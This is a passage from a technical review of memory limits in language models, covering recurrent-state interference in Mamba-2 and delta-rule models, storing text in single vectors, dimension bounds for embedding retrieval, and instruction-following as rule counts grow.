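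With this method, Falcon-Mamba solved the task almost completely, and its recall no longer depended on the number of facts. The method also helped on ordinary text. The table gives Falcon-Mamba's scores on HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with chunks of 3,000 tokens.

| Length group | Whole text | One chunk at random | Most certain chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4K | 36.4 | 35.5 | 39.7 |
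| 4–8K | 21.2 | 23.0 | 37.1 |
| Over 8K | 18.4 | 27.6 | 35.2 |

In the group with the longest texts, the model did better with a random chunk than with the whole text, even though a random chunk often leaves out the answer. The extra text evidently did more harm than the missing evidence. This differs from the recall test, however, because the longer texts also contained distracting passages and could exceed the model's 8,000-token training length.

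On LongBench, a collection of 16 long-text tasks, the method raised the overall scores of four recurrent models by 14% to 51%. Each result uses the best of three chunk sizes, which somewhat inflates the gains, although chunk size made little difference on most tasks. On the harder LongBench v2, Falcon3-Mamba scored 30.8 with chunking, slightly above the 30.0 of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model did much better than guessing, which would score 25.

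Chunking works partly because it keeps one state per chunk while the model reads, so memory grows with the text instead of staying fixed. At 128,000 tokens, keeping 64 states raised peak memory only from 35.7 to 37.3 gigabytes, and processing time fell from 36.2 seconds to 26.9. But a model that answers from one chunk can't combine facts from two, so chunking doesn't help with counts or comparisons that span the whole text.

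### A large state that never learns to forget

A larger state isn't always safer, even though too small a state can cause interference. Chen and colleagues asked Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens to find a five-digit number in repeated filler such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens, but their accuracy was poor or zero beyond 16,000.

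The models failed even when the number was near the end. A state that fades should lose its oldest content first, so a simple lack of storage would not produce this pattern. Chen and colleagues propose that the models kept too much old content in the state, where it interfered with everything they wrote afterwards.

In the two-number example, halving the old state before adding the third fact would reduce it from (10, 20) to (5, 10), and adding the fact would then bring it to (23, 34). A query for the third fact would return 41 instead of 52. The correct value is 30, so forgetting halves the error for the newest fact, but it also halves the stored values of the two older facts.

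Mamba-2 can discard old content by using a smaller α, but some of its heads barely did. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight plotted heads still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's content after 8,000 tokens. Training did not lead them to discard it, because a model whose state can hold a whole training sequence without much interference predicts best by keeping everything. Training also does not correct the errors this causes on longer inputs.

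Changes during training support this account. Chen and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 model on sequences of 512 tokens and tested it at intervals. Early in training, the model could find a recent number in inputs longer than 512 tokens. With more training, its retrieval improved on inputs up to that length and got worse on longer ones. Chen and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data in ways that fail on other data.

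Two changes made trained models forget more without retraining. The first multiplied every α by 0.9999 and weakened new entries by a quarter. Over 32,000 tokens, that factor alone reduces the original content to about 4%. The second subtracted the contribution of all tokens before a recent window. Both changes reduced errors on long inputs, but the first made predictions on short inputs worse.

These changes also keep the state within the range seen in training, so they don't prove that interference is the cause. In some heads, a few of the state's numbers became extremely large once the input exceeded the training length. Later computations then received values unlike any in training, which could cause errors even if the stored facts did not interfere with one another.

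### The threshold for learning to forget

Chen and colleagues predicted that each state size has a minimum training length, above which the model learns to forget and below which it doesn't. To find it, they trained models with different state sizes at different lengths and gave each one inputs of a million tokens. A model passed if its prediction error, averaged over 128 inputs, never rose above twice the highest value within its training length. The threshold followed a straight line,

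T = 5.172 N − 4.469,

where N is the state size in millions of numbers and T is the training length in thousands of tokens. For the 370-million-parameter model, with N = 12.9, this gives about 62,000 tokens, nearly eight times the length its developers had used.

The line fits closely, with an R² above 0.999, but it is based on very few models. It can't be exact for small states, since it gives a threshold just below zero for the smallest model in the study. The largest model, with a state of 19.3 million numbers, still failed at the training lengths the researchers had the resources to try, so they never found its threshold. The result is for Mamba-2 and may not carry over to recurrent models that update their states differently.

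A model can pass the million-token test by keeping its predictions stable, without remembering a million tokens. Chen and colleagues measured memory separately, as the longest input in which a model found the five-digit number more than 95% of the time. That length grew exponentially with state size and reached 256,000 tokens for the 370-million-parameter model after further training. The filler repeated the same few sentences, so a longer input contained hardly any more information, and unrelated facts would fill the state much sooner.

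### Enlarging the state after training

Training a model with a large state from the start takes a lot of compute. In *StateX* (2025), Shen, Chen and colleagues instead enlarged the states of two already trained models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, and then trained them on another 10 billion tokens, in sequences of 64,000 tokens. For comparison, they gave the original models the same extra training.

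How to enlarge a state depends on the architecture. Gated linear attention (GLA), a close relative of Mamba-2, has several heads, each with its own keys and values. Four heads, each with a d by e state, hold 4de numbers in total. Merging them into one head gives a 4d by 4e state, which holds 16de numbers, without adding any parameters. Mamba-2's heads share their keys, so merging them doesn't work. Shen and colleagues instead lengthened the keys from 128 to 512 numbers, which added less than 1% to the parameter count.

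They enlarged only some layers, because changing too many caused a sharp drop in performance that the extra training couldn't repair. The total state grew by half in both models, from 12.6 to 18.9 million numbers in GLA and from 25.0 to 37.4 million in Mamba-2. The table shows how often each model found a number hidden in a long text.

| Input length | GLA, original state | GLA, larger state | Mamba-2, original state | Mamba-2, larger state |
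|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 74% | 93% | 83% | 94% |
| 8K | 41% | 77% | 43% | 61% |
| 16K | 13% | 34% | 30% | 32% |
| 32K | 1% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

The two models took different tests, so scores can be compared only within each model. GLA searched repeated filler, while Mamba-2 searched essays, which add new information as they get longer. The larger state helped both models up to 8,000 tokens, but it made no difference to Mamba-2 at 32,000. On question answering with texts of at most 2,000 tokens, scores rose only slightly, from 43.7 to 45.1 for GLA and from 49.5 to 50.1 for Mamba-2. Training with the larger state was about 4 to 5% slower.

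A larger state should also raise the training length a model needs to learn to forget. The line from *Stuffed Mamba* puts that length at about 125,000 tokens for the original Mamba-2 model here and 189,000 for the enlarged one, though both estimates extend the line well beyond the sizes it was fitted to. Shen and colleagues trained both models at 64,000 tokens and tested retrieval only up to that length, so their results can't show whether the larger state makes failures on longer inputs worse.

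### Updates that enlarge the state by themselves

Some newer recurrent models replace simple addition with the delta rule. The model first looks up what the state returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. In the two-number example, the state (10, 20) returns 22 for the third key. The value should be 30, so the model writes a difference of 8 and the state becomes (14.8, 26.4). The third fact then reads back as exactly 30. The first still suffers interference, but much less, reading back as 14.8 rather than the 28 that simple addition gives.

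Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* that one version of this rule can fail for a reason unrelated to the number of facts. In Gated DeltaNet-2, the model chooses which parts of a key to use to look up the old content it will remove, but it subtracts that content along the whole key. Because of this mismatch, an erasure can make the state larger.

If the state is (1, −1), the key is (0.6, 0.8), and the lookup uses only the first part of the key, the lookup returns 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the whole key leaves (0.64, −1.48), so the state's length grows from 1.41 to 1.61. Zhang and colleagues prove that whenever the lookup and the subtraction point in different directions, some state grows this way. They also construct a sequence in which the state grows without limit after a single fact.

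In practice, three of eight training runs with sequences of 64,000 tokens ended because the numbers became too large for the computer's format. In one run that the researchers replayed, the overflow came at token 52,736. A value that starts at 1 and grows by an average of only 0.17% per token would pass the limit of a 32-bit number by then.

To check that new content wasn't responsible, Zhang and colleagues blocked all writing after the first 64 updates of that sequence. The state of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing in magnitude, while the states of two related models shrank. More capacity would not have solved this problem, because the model was no longer storing anything new. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat capacity and numerical stability as separate questions.

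Instability can still reduce capacity. Before the overflow, nearly all of the state's content had collapsed into a single direction, leaving little room to store separate facts. The training error was of little use for detecting the problem. One run finished normally even though a number in its state had exceeded 10³⁶.

Their remedy uses the same part of the key for the lookup and the subtraction, so erasing can never make the state longer. In the example, the state becomes (0.64, −1), which has a length of 1.19. A second change restores some of the writing that this restriction would prevent. The average score on RULER, the long-input benchmark, rose from 4.8 to 11.6 at 128,000 tokens with no increase in state size. Both scores are low, and the comparison uses only one training run per model.

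### Adding attention layers

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which keep a record of individual tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a 2026 report on a model with 80 billion parameters, describes a common arrangement of three recurrent layers for every layer of full attention. The recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a delta rule with separate rates of forgetting for different parts of the state. Only a quarter of the layers have a growing cache, so the model needs roughly a quarter of the cache of a comparable transformer.

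Zhang and colleagues trained recurrent and hybrid versions of the same models, each with about 1.6 billion parameters and the same three-to-one ratio. The table shows their average RULER scores out of 100, with the recurrent version first.

| Update rule | 32K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention | 16.5 → 24.3 | 14.6 → 14.5 | 10.0 → 8.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 15.9 → 25.4 | 13.0 → 15.5 | 4.8 → 8.6 |
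| Stable Gated DeltaNet-2 | 17.4 → 31.7 | 16.3 → 18.7 | 11.6 → 8.8 |

At 32,000 tokens, attention layers raised every score by at least 7 points. In the stable model, accuracy on finding hidden items rose from 29.9% to 59.1%. At 64,000 tokens, the full training length, the gains were small or absent. At 128,000, two of the three hybrids did worse than their recurrent versions. Storing every token doesn't ensure that a model can find the right one, especially at distances longer than any in its training. The study included no pure transformer, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between recurrent models and full attention the hybrids closed.

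Much of the storage problem remains when a recurrent model also has attention layers that see only nearby tokens. Ben-Kish and colleagues tested RecurrentGemma-IT-9B, a Google model that combines recurrent layers with this local attention. On the longest HotPotQA inputs, it scored 12.2 when it read the whole text and 43.9 when it answered from a single chunk.

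## A long text stored in a single vector

A recurrent state holds millions of numbers. An embedding holds a few thousand, yet developers often use one to stand for a whole text, either to shorten a prompt or to find the text in a search. The counting argument used for recurrent states also gives an upper limit here. An embedding in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 16.97 bits, so the vector has room for

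65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,860

arbitrary tokens. That figure says nothing about whether a network can find such a vector, or do anything with it except repeat the text.

### How much text one vector can reproduce

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this room a model can use. They froze a trained language model, put one extra vector in front of its input, and adjusted the numbers in that vector until the model predicted the tokens of a chosen text. Each text got its own vector. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly.

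The table shows the longest texts that passed, in tokens.

| Model | Old books | New fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The books may have been in the models' training data, but the fan fiction can't have been because it appeared after October 2024, so memorization doesn't explain the results. Random words were harder to store because the model can't predict them from the words before.

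Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured the limit in bits of surprise. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, that token carries 3 bits of surprise, and the total over a text is how much information the vector must supply. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector removed about 4,900 bits of surprise for books, 4,800 for fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. A text fits in the vector if its total surprise is below the model's limit, regardless of the text's length.

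At 1,568 tokens, the vector supplied about 7% of the 65,536 bits available. This is the fairest comparison with the theoretical limit, which assumes tokens that nobody can predict. Counting all 1,568 tokens gives about 41% of the limit, but the model would have guessed some of them without the vector. Counting only the correct tokens that the vector added, about 1,094, gives 28%.

How much text can be recovered from a vector depends as much on the model reading it as on the vector's size. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have embeddings of the same size, but the Llama model could recover about three times as much text. The amount of text recovered grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 of them. The recurrent model Mamba-1.4B stored 512 tokens in one vector, so the ability isn't limited to transformers.

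Finding these vectors required a separate search for each text. Kuratov and colleagues report that networks trained to compress text in a single pass usually fit no more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss. Their result shows that a vector can hold far more, but it doesn't provide a quick way to compute such vectors.

### Errors in the first two tokens

A model with 99% accuracy on this test may still fail to reproduce the text on its own, because the test gives it the correct earlier tokens at every step, even after a mistake. In ordinary use, it has to continue from its own output. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors fell mostly on the first two tokens. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the model predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly when given the correct earlier tokens, but only 0.4% when it generated the text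 on its own.

In another set, with texts of 1,568 tokens, the two figures were 99.96% and 40%. The 40% average had a standard deviation of 49 points, as would be expected if about four texts in ten were recovered in full and the rest failed almost completely.

Tarasov and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the text one token at a time. They optimized a vector until the model reproduced the first token, then added the second and continued optimizing the same vector. They repeated this until they could no longer get the model to reproduce the text perfectly within a fixed number of steps. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens this way, with no errors even when generating the text on its own.

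The limits partly reflect the search method. Pythia-1.4B reproduced 430 tokens perfectly in this study, compared with the 160 that Kuratov and colleagues had reached with a looser standard. Optimizing through a smaller set of adjustable coordinates raised SmolLM2-1.7B's average from 335 tokens to 957. All these numbers are therefore lower bounds on what a vector can hold.

Recovering the text also takes many layers. When the researchers kept only the first layer of Qwen3-8B and briefly retrained it, a vector could hold 119 tokens. With eight layers it held 625, and with the full 36-layer model it held 774. The researchers suggest that the layers gradually unpack what the vector contains.

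### Why a perfect copy can be useless

If a vector carried the meaning of a passage, putting it before that passage should do little harm. Tarasov and colleagues tested this, keeping the original text in the prompt, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Each had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table includes only vectors from which the model could reproduce the text perfectly, more than 95% of them for these models.

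| Model | HellaSwag, text alone | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text alone | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |

The model that could store the most text also lost the most accuracy. When models had to write their answers to MMLU questions instead of ranking given options, accuracy fell to nearly zero, and no reply contained an answer the scoring program could read. A random vector in the same place did almost no harm, so the optimized contents of the vector caused the damage.

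To find where the damage happened, the researchers blocked attention to the vector at chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Blocking the first several layers restored normal HellaSwag accuracy, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed low until the blocking reached the early layers. The vector seems to trigger recitation and disrupt the model's normal reading through the same early computations.

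Some layers gave the vector 20 to 60% of their attention. The layers where its share was highest came late in the network, and blocking any one of them changed little, so relying on attention weights alone would have meant picking the wrong layers. The same caution applies to Liu's measurements of attention in long prompts.

The experiment always included the text alongside the vector, so it shows that the vector interferes with reading, but not that the vector contains no usable meaning. Testing whether it does would require removing the text, keeping the vector and asking questions about the content.

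There are other reasons to doubt that a vector must encode a text's meaning to reproduce it. The vector only has to trigger the right sequence of predictions in one frozen model, and it can do this even for random words, which have no overall meaning. Tarasov and colleagues also found that optimizing a vector for the same text with different step sizes produced vectors nearly at right angles to each other, which look unrelated even though they generate identical text. Similarly, a compressed file preserves every word of a document, but its bytes don't help answer a question until a program unpacks them. In terms of the four stages, the failure occurs at use, after the text has been stored successfully.

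### Which documents a search can return

In search, an embedding model turns every document into a vector in advance, then turns each query into a vector of the same size. The system compares the query with each document by multiplying the numbers in the same positions of their vectors and adding up the products. It returns the k documents with the highest totals. The document vectors don't have to contain enough information to reproduce the text, but they do have to give the relevant documents the highest totals for every possible query.

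If vectors have too few dimensions (numbers per vector), no query can return certain combinations of documents as its top results. Suppose each document's vector is a single number, and three documents have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks them 3, 2, 1, and a negative query ranks them 1, 2, 3, so no query can return the first and third documents as its top two.

Two dimensions are enough for queries to return every possible pair from three documents, but not from four. Most embedding models give all vectors the same length, so in two dimensions the documents lie on a circle. With three documents spaced evenly around it, a query pointing between any two returns that pair. With four, a query can return neighbours but never two documents on opposite sides, because one of the documents between them always scores higher than one of the pair, so only four of the six pairs are possible.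 In three dimensions, placing the four documents at the corners of a regular tetrahedron makes all six pairs possible.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, turned this into a general bound. Suppose that all vectors have length 1, and that for every group of k documents out of n, some query scores each member at least 2γ above every other document. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

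d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups. Two queries that return different groups must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere. For all pairs from a million documents and γ = 0.1, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ groups, and the bound is 12 dimensions. For all groups of ten, it is 52.

The required gap γ is essential. An earlier version of the paper used a bound without one, but 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough when no gap is required, however many documents there are. For k = 2, five numbers per document would be enough to retrieve any pair from a billion documents, but the scores would differ by amounts far too small for a computer to store reliably.

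*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows how many dimensions are enough, which a lower bound can't do. The paper proves that the largest possible γ for all groups of k is about 1/(2√k), even with unlimited dimensions. It also proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k × ln(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient to get a γ of that order for n documents. For pairs, going from a thousand documents to a billion multiplies this requirement by only about three.

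Their result also shows that γ can't exceed about 0.016 for groups of 1,000 documents. In the first paper, Weller and colleagues list a minimum of 3,296 dimensions for groups of that size from a million documents at γ = 0.1, close to the 4,096 of the largest embeddings in common research use. No number of dimensions can achieve that γ, so a system that returns 1,000 documents must accept smaller gaps.

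Weller and colleagues also looked for the practical limit by optimizing the vectors directly, without any text or encoder. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the optimization could no longer make every pair of documents retrievable. With 12 dimensions it failed at 47 documents, and with 45 dimensions at 626. They fitted a cubic curve to these results and extended it to 4,096 dimensions, where it predicts failure at about 250 million documents.

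That prediction depends on the training method. The optimization used InfoNCE, a training objective that applies a softmax across the documents, so raising one document's share lowers the others'. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid objective, which scores each query-document pair separately as a match or not. With this objective, they needed close to the theoretical five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The curve therefore reflects the behavior of InfoNCE rather than the capacity of the space. Neither experiment shows which objective works better for encoders that process real text.

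### A test that asks who likes what

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real embedding models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing just under 50 things that an invented person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries is a question about who likes a particular thing, and exactly two documents answer it. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, the smallest number that can give every query a different pair (46 documents form 1,035 pairs). A smaller version of the dataset contains only those 46 documents.

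The table gives recall, the share of correct documents found among the top 2 or top 100 results. On the small version, choosing two documents at random would score about 4%.

| Method | Full, top 2 | Full, top 100 | Small, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, one vector | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding, one vector | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Promptriever, one vector | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
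| GTE-ModernColBERT, many vectors | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25, word matching | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |

GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token. It matches each query token to the most similar token in the document and adds up the similarity scores, so "apples" in a query can directly match "apples" in a list. BM25, a method from the 1990s, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In effect, it has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary.

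Word matching handles synonyms poorly. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

The documents were easy to understand. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, received all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt and answered every query correctly. It could compare each query with the full text, whereas an embedding model has to compress each document before receiving the query.

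### Whether the vectors were too small

Weller and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain the scores on LIMIT, which they present as an example of the limit set by dimension. The theorem requires only 3 dimensions for all pairs from 46 documents at γ = 0.1. Their direct optimization succeeded with 12, and the models in the table have more than 3,000. They acknowledge that the failures on the small version of LIMIT suggest other weaknesses.

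A simple calculation suggests that 4,096 dimensions are enough for the full version too. If every item has a random direction and each person is represented by the sum of their 50 items, scaled to length 1, a query for one item scores about 1/√50, or 0.14, with the people who like it. Its scores with everyone else scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so the highest of 50,000 such scores would be around 0.07. Even this crude scheme would usually rank the right two people first. With 1,024 dimensions, the highest score among the other people could reach about 0.15, and the scheme would start to fail.

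Training experiments support the same conclusion. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model on similar questions about other items, and its recall in the top 10 on LIMIT was at most 2.8%. When they trained it on the test questions, recall in the top 2 reached 85.5% with only 32 dimensions and 96.5% with 1,024. Training could find suitable vectors, but what the model learned from one set of items didn't carry over to another.

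In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on 20 datasets, including LIMIT and sets of real questions. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, used the known answers to search for the best possible query vector. With the resulting vectors, recall was above 95% on nearly every dataset, even with DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions. The exception was a collection about COVID-19 in which a typical query had more than 500 relevant documents. With the query vectors that models produced themselves, recall was rarely above 50% and often below 25%.

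After fine-tuning, the models again did well on the training queries but poorly on new ones. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, Qwen3-Embedding-4B reached an average recall of 98% on training queries and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT, it reached 100% on training queries and 7% on new ones, although every correct document had appeared in training. A fine-tuned model that stores many vectors per text scored 99.8% on the new LIMIT queries.

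Wikum and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is more often in encoding queries than in the geometry of the documents. Their evidence against the geometry explanation is stronger than their evidence for the query explanation. Even random document vectors would pass their test when a query has only two correct answers. In 768 dimensions, a query halfway between two random vectors scores about 0.71 with each, while its highest score with 50,000 others would be around 0.17. Passing the test therefore rules out a shortage of dimensions, but it doesn't show that the document vectors are arranged by meaning. If they aren't, no query encoder could learn a rule that works for new questions, and the problem would lie partly in the document vectors.

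They also prove that finding good query vectors can be hard in principle. In their artificial task, changing one keyword in a query can make entirely different documents the correct results. A small network could represent the correct rule, but any learner that uses only averages over its training data would need exponentially many averages to do better than guessing. This limit applies to common forms of gradient training under certain conditions. The proof shows that such tasks exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary search is one of them.

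### What longer vectors add

On ordinary search questions, extra dimensions help at first and then make almost no difference. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained 13 encoders of 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each with several vector sizes. They measured how well a model separated a relevant passage from 256 random ones, using an error score L that is lower for better models. The results closely followed

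L(D) = A / D^α + δ,

where D is the number of dimensions, A and α describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the error that remains however long the vector is. For a BERT model with 109 million parameters on one set of web search questions, A was 96.42, α was 1.33 and δ was 0.342. The formula gives an error of 0.72 at 64 dimensions, 0.40 at 256, 0.35 at 1,024 and 0.34 at 4,096.

Using a larger encoder often helped more than using a longer vector. On the same questions, a model with 29 million parameters and 8,192-dimensional vectors did worse than one with 41 million parameters and 256-dimensional vectors, which take up a thirty-second of the storage.

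These curves are consistent with the low scores on LIMIT, because separating one passage from random ones doesn't require retrieving unusual combinations of documents. One model can even beat another on common benchmarks and do worse on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues report that Qwen3 Embedding scored 62.8 on BEIR, a standard collection of search tasks, while Promptriever scored 56.4. On LIMIT, Qwen3 Embedding found only about a quarter as many of the correct documents in its top 100 as Promptriever did.

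The scaling law was also less reliable on tasks unlike the training data. Killingback and colleagues tested the encoders on legal questions and on descriptions of scientific papers. Longer vectors still tended to help, but not consistently, and several BERT models got worse at finding papers as their vectors grew. Those models were trained partly to match another model's scores, and the researchers suspect that longer vectors let them match those scores too closely to generalize well. The encoders trained without those scores did not show the same decline.

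## Hundreds of instructions in one prompt

A model given a list of instructions has to act on all of them in the same answer, whereas a model searching a long text can ignore most of it. The instructions that developers write for AI products can include dozens of rules on length, tone, format and safety. It is hard to tell whether a long list overloads a model, because the rules usually apply to the same piece of writing and so make each other harder to follow.

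### Five hundred words to include

In IFScale, a test by Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), a model writes a business report that must contain every word on a list. The list has 10 to 500 words, in steps of 10, and a program checks which of them appear. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500, according to Kutomanov's review of such tests.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three patterns of decline. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a critical number of words, then got worse quickly and became erratic. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined roughly linearly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, fastest at the start. A model's performance on a short list is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on a long one, especially if the model has a threshold.

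On long lists, most errors were omissions. To see whether order mattered, Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the rate in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 on short lists and peaked on lists of 150 to 200 words, where models missed late words noticeably more often than early ones. On the longest lists, the errors were again spread evenly. A model may do better on early words while it can still handle part of the list, and lose that advantage once it is failing throughout, but the error rates alone can't confirm this. The direction of the effect also varies by model. Kutomanov cites work by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 included early words more often and Llama 3 8B late ones.

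IFScale scores each word separately, so accumulated errors can't explain the decline. But the task itself gets harder as the list grows. The researchers repeated a request if the model refused, returned a bare list of words, or wrote something that another model judged incoherent, so every word had to fit into one sensible report. Even a writer with unlimited memory would struggle to place the five-hundredth word. It is unknown how much of the decline comes from overload and how much from the difficulty of fitting so many words into one report.

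### How a judge model hides failures

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, kept the task the same while adding requirements. They gave each of 216 writing tasks between 1 and 10 formatting requirements from a set of 15, leaving out combinations that conflicted. They also gave each of 500 programming problems between 1 and 6 style rules. All ten models they tested met fewer of their requirements as the number grew, but the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable.

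That separation doesn't always hold. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which a formatting requirement reduced one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93% to 27%.

GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers appears to fall by different amounts depending on how the answers are checked. Harada and colleagues compared two checkers, a program that tested each requirement and GPT-4o acting as judge.

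| Requirements | Fully correct, by program | Fully correct, by judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

A researcher relying on the judge would have reported a fall of 16 points instead of 36. The judge could have produced this error by being about equally lenient at five and ten requirements. If it passed every correct answer, it also passed 24.1 of the 42.6 faulty answers per hundred at five requirements (57%) and 44.4 of 78.7 at ten (56%). A judge that passes the same share of faulty answers at every load inflates scores most where models fail most, which makes any decline look smaller than it is.

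Judges can also reject correct answers. Kutomanov reports that the judge in SEQUOR, a test of rules that apply throughout a conversation, rejected 11.5% of them. That error rate is about as large as the decline SEQUOR measured over 50 turns with a single rule. In FollowBench, another test of combined requirements, a judge agreed with human experts in 88% of cases, but in only 67% when the researchers asked it to assess overall quality instead. The experts agreed with each other only 85% of the time, so there may be no exact standard for a judge to meet on requirements about style or content.

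Harada and colleagues also asked whether a developer could predict compliance without testing every combination of rules. A simple regression on the number of requirements predicted the share of fully correct answers with an error of about 10%, even for combinations that were not in its training data. When trained on up to nine requirements, it predicted the score at ten with an average error of 3 percentage points. About 500 writing samples or 300 programming samples were enough to fit it. The prediction holds only for a given set of rules, because success rates vary widely between rules. With only one requirement, GPT-4o hit an exact number of characters 62% of the time and always avoided commas.

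### Eighty rules and almost no perfect answers

IFScale's published results cover models available by mid-2025. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with two open Qwen models. Each model had to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, all of which a program could check. Every prompt included the same five rules, which set the essay's word count, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words.

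Eliav wrote the rules in four formats (markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and put them either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message. With 80 rules, the models almost always broke at least one, regardless of format or placement. Three of them never produced an answer that followed every rule, and the other two produced one in 0.6% and 1.9% of cases.

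Accumulated errors alone could bring a score this close to zero. If a model follows all 10 rules with probability P and its error rate per rule stays constant, it should follow all 40 with probability P⁴ and all 80 with probability P⁸. The table compares these predictions with Eliav's results, which pool 160 answers for each model and number of rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 40 rules, predicted | 40 rules, observed | 80 rules, predicted | 80 rules, observed |
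|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 77% | 23.8% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 71% | 31.2% | 51% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 52% | 11.9% | 27% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 28% | 10.0% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 12% | 9.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

Accumulated errors explain nearly all of Qwen 27B's decline. The other four models did much worse than predicted, so their error rate per rule must have risen. Clustered errors can't explain the shortfall, because they would have raised the scores. The mix of rules can't explain it either, because the average rule became easier as the list grew. The five fixed rules were harder than the word rules, and their share of the list fell from half at 10 rules to a sixteenth at 80.

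A stricter prediction uses the change from 10 to 20 rules, where Eliav added only word rules. Claude Sonnet 5's predicted score is still 48% at 40 rules and 20% at 80, well above what Eliav observed. Qwen 35B's predicted score is 17% at 40 rules, and chance could explain the difference from the observed 10%. The evidence of a rising error rate is therefore strong for three of the five models.

Part of the rise for Gemini came from answers that contained no essay. When the rules were given as prose or a table, many of its answers to prompts with 40 or more rules contained only the end of what seemed to be its hidden reasoning about whether it had followed the rules. Overload could explain the rest of the rise, but the essay also got harder to write as the required and banned words accumulated.

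Where the rules were placed affected how many of them a model followed, even when no answer was perfect. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. Eliav found no format that worked best for every model. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

### Replacing words in a text without meaning

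Kutomanov designed his word-replacement task to keep the difficulty of each rule constant as the list grows. The model must rewrite a text of random nouns, ten to a line, making every replacement and changing nothing else.

Each design feature rules out an explanation other than load. Because the text has no meaning, the model can't fail by misunderstanding it, and because a program generates each text at random, the model can't recall the answer from training. The vocabulary consists of 2,220 one-syllable nouns, each a single token, so a replacement is either right or wrong. No word appears in two rules, and no replacement word occurs in the original text, so rules can't form chains.

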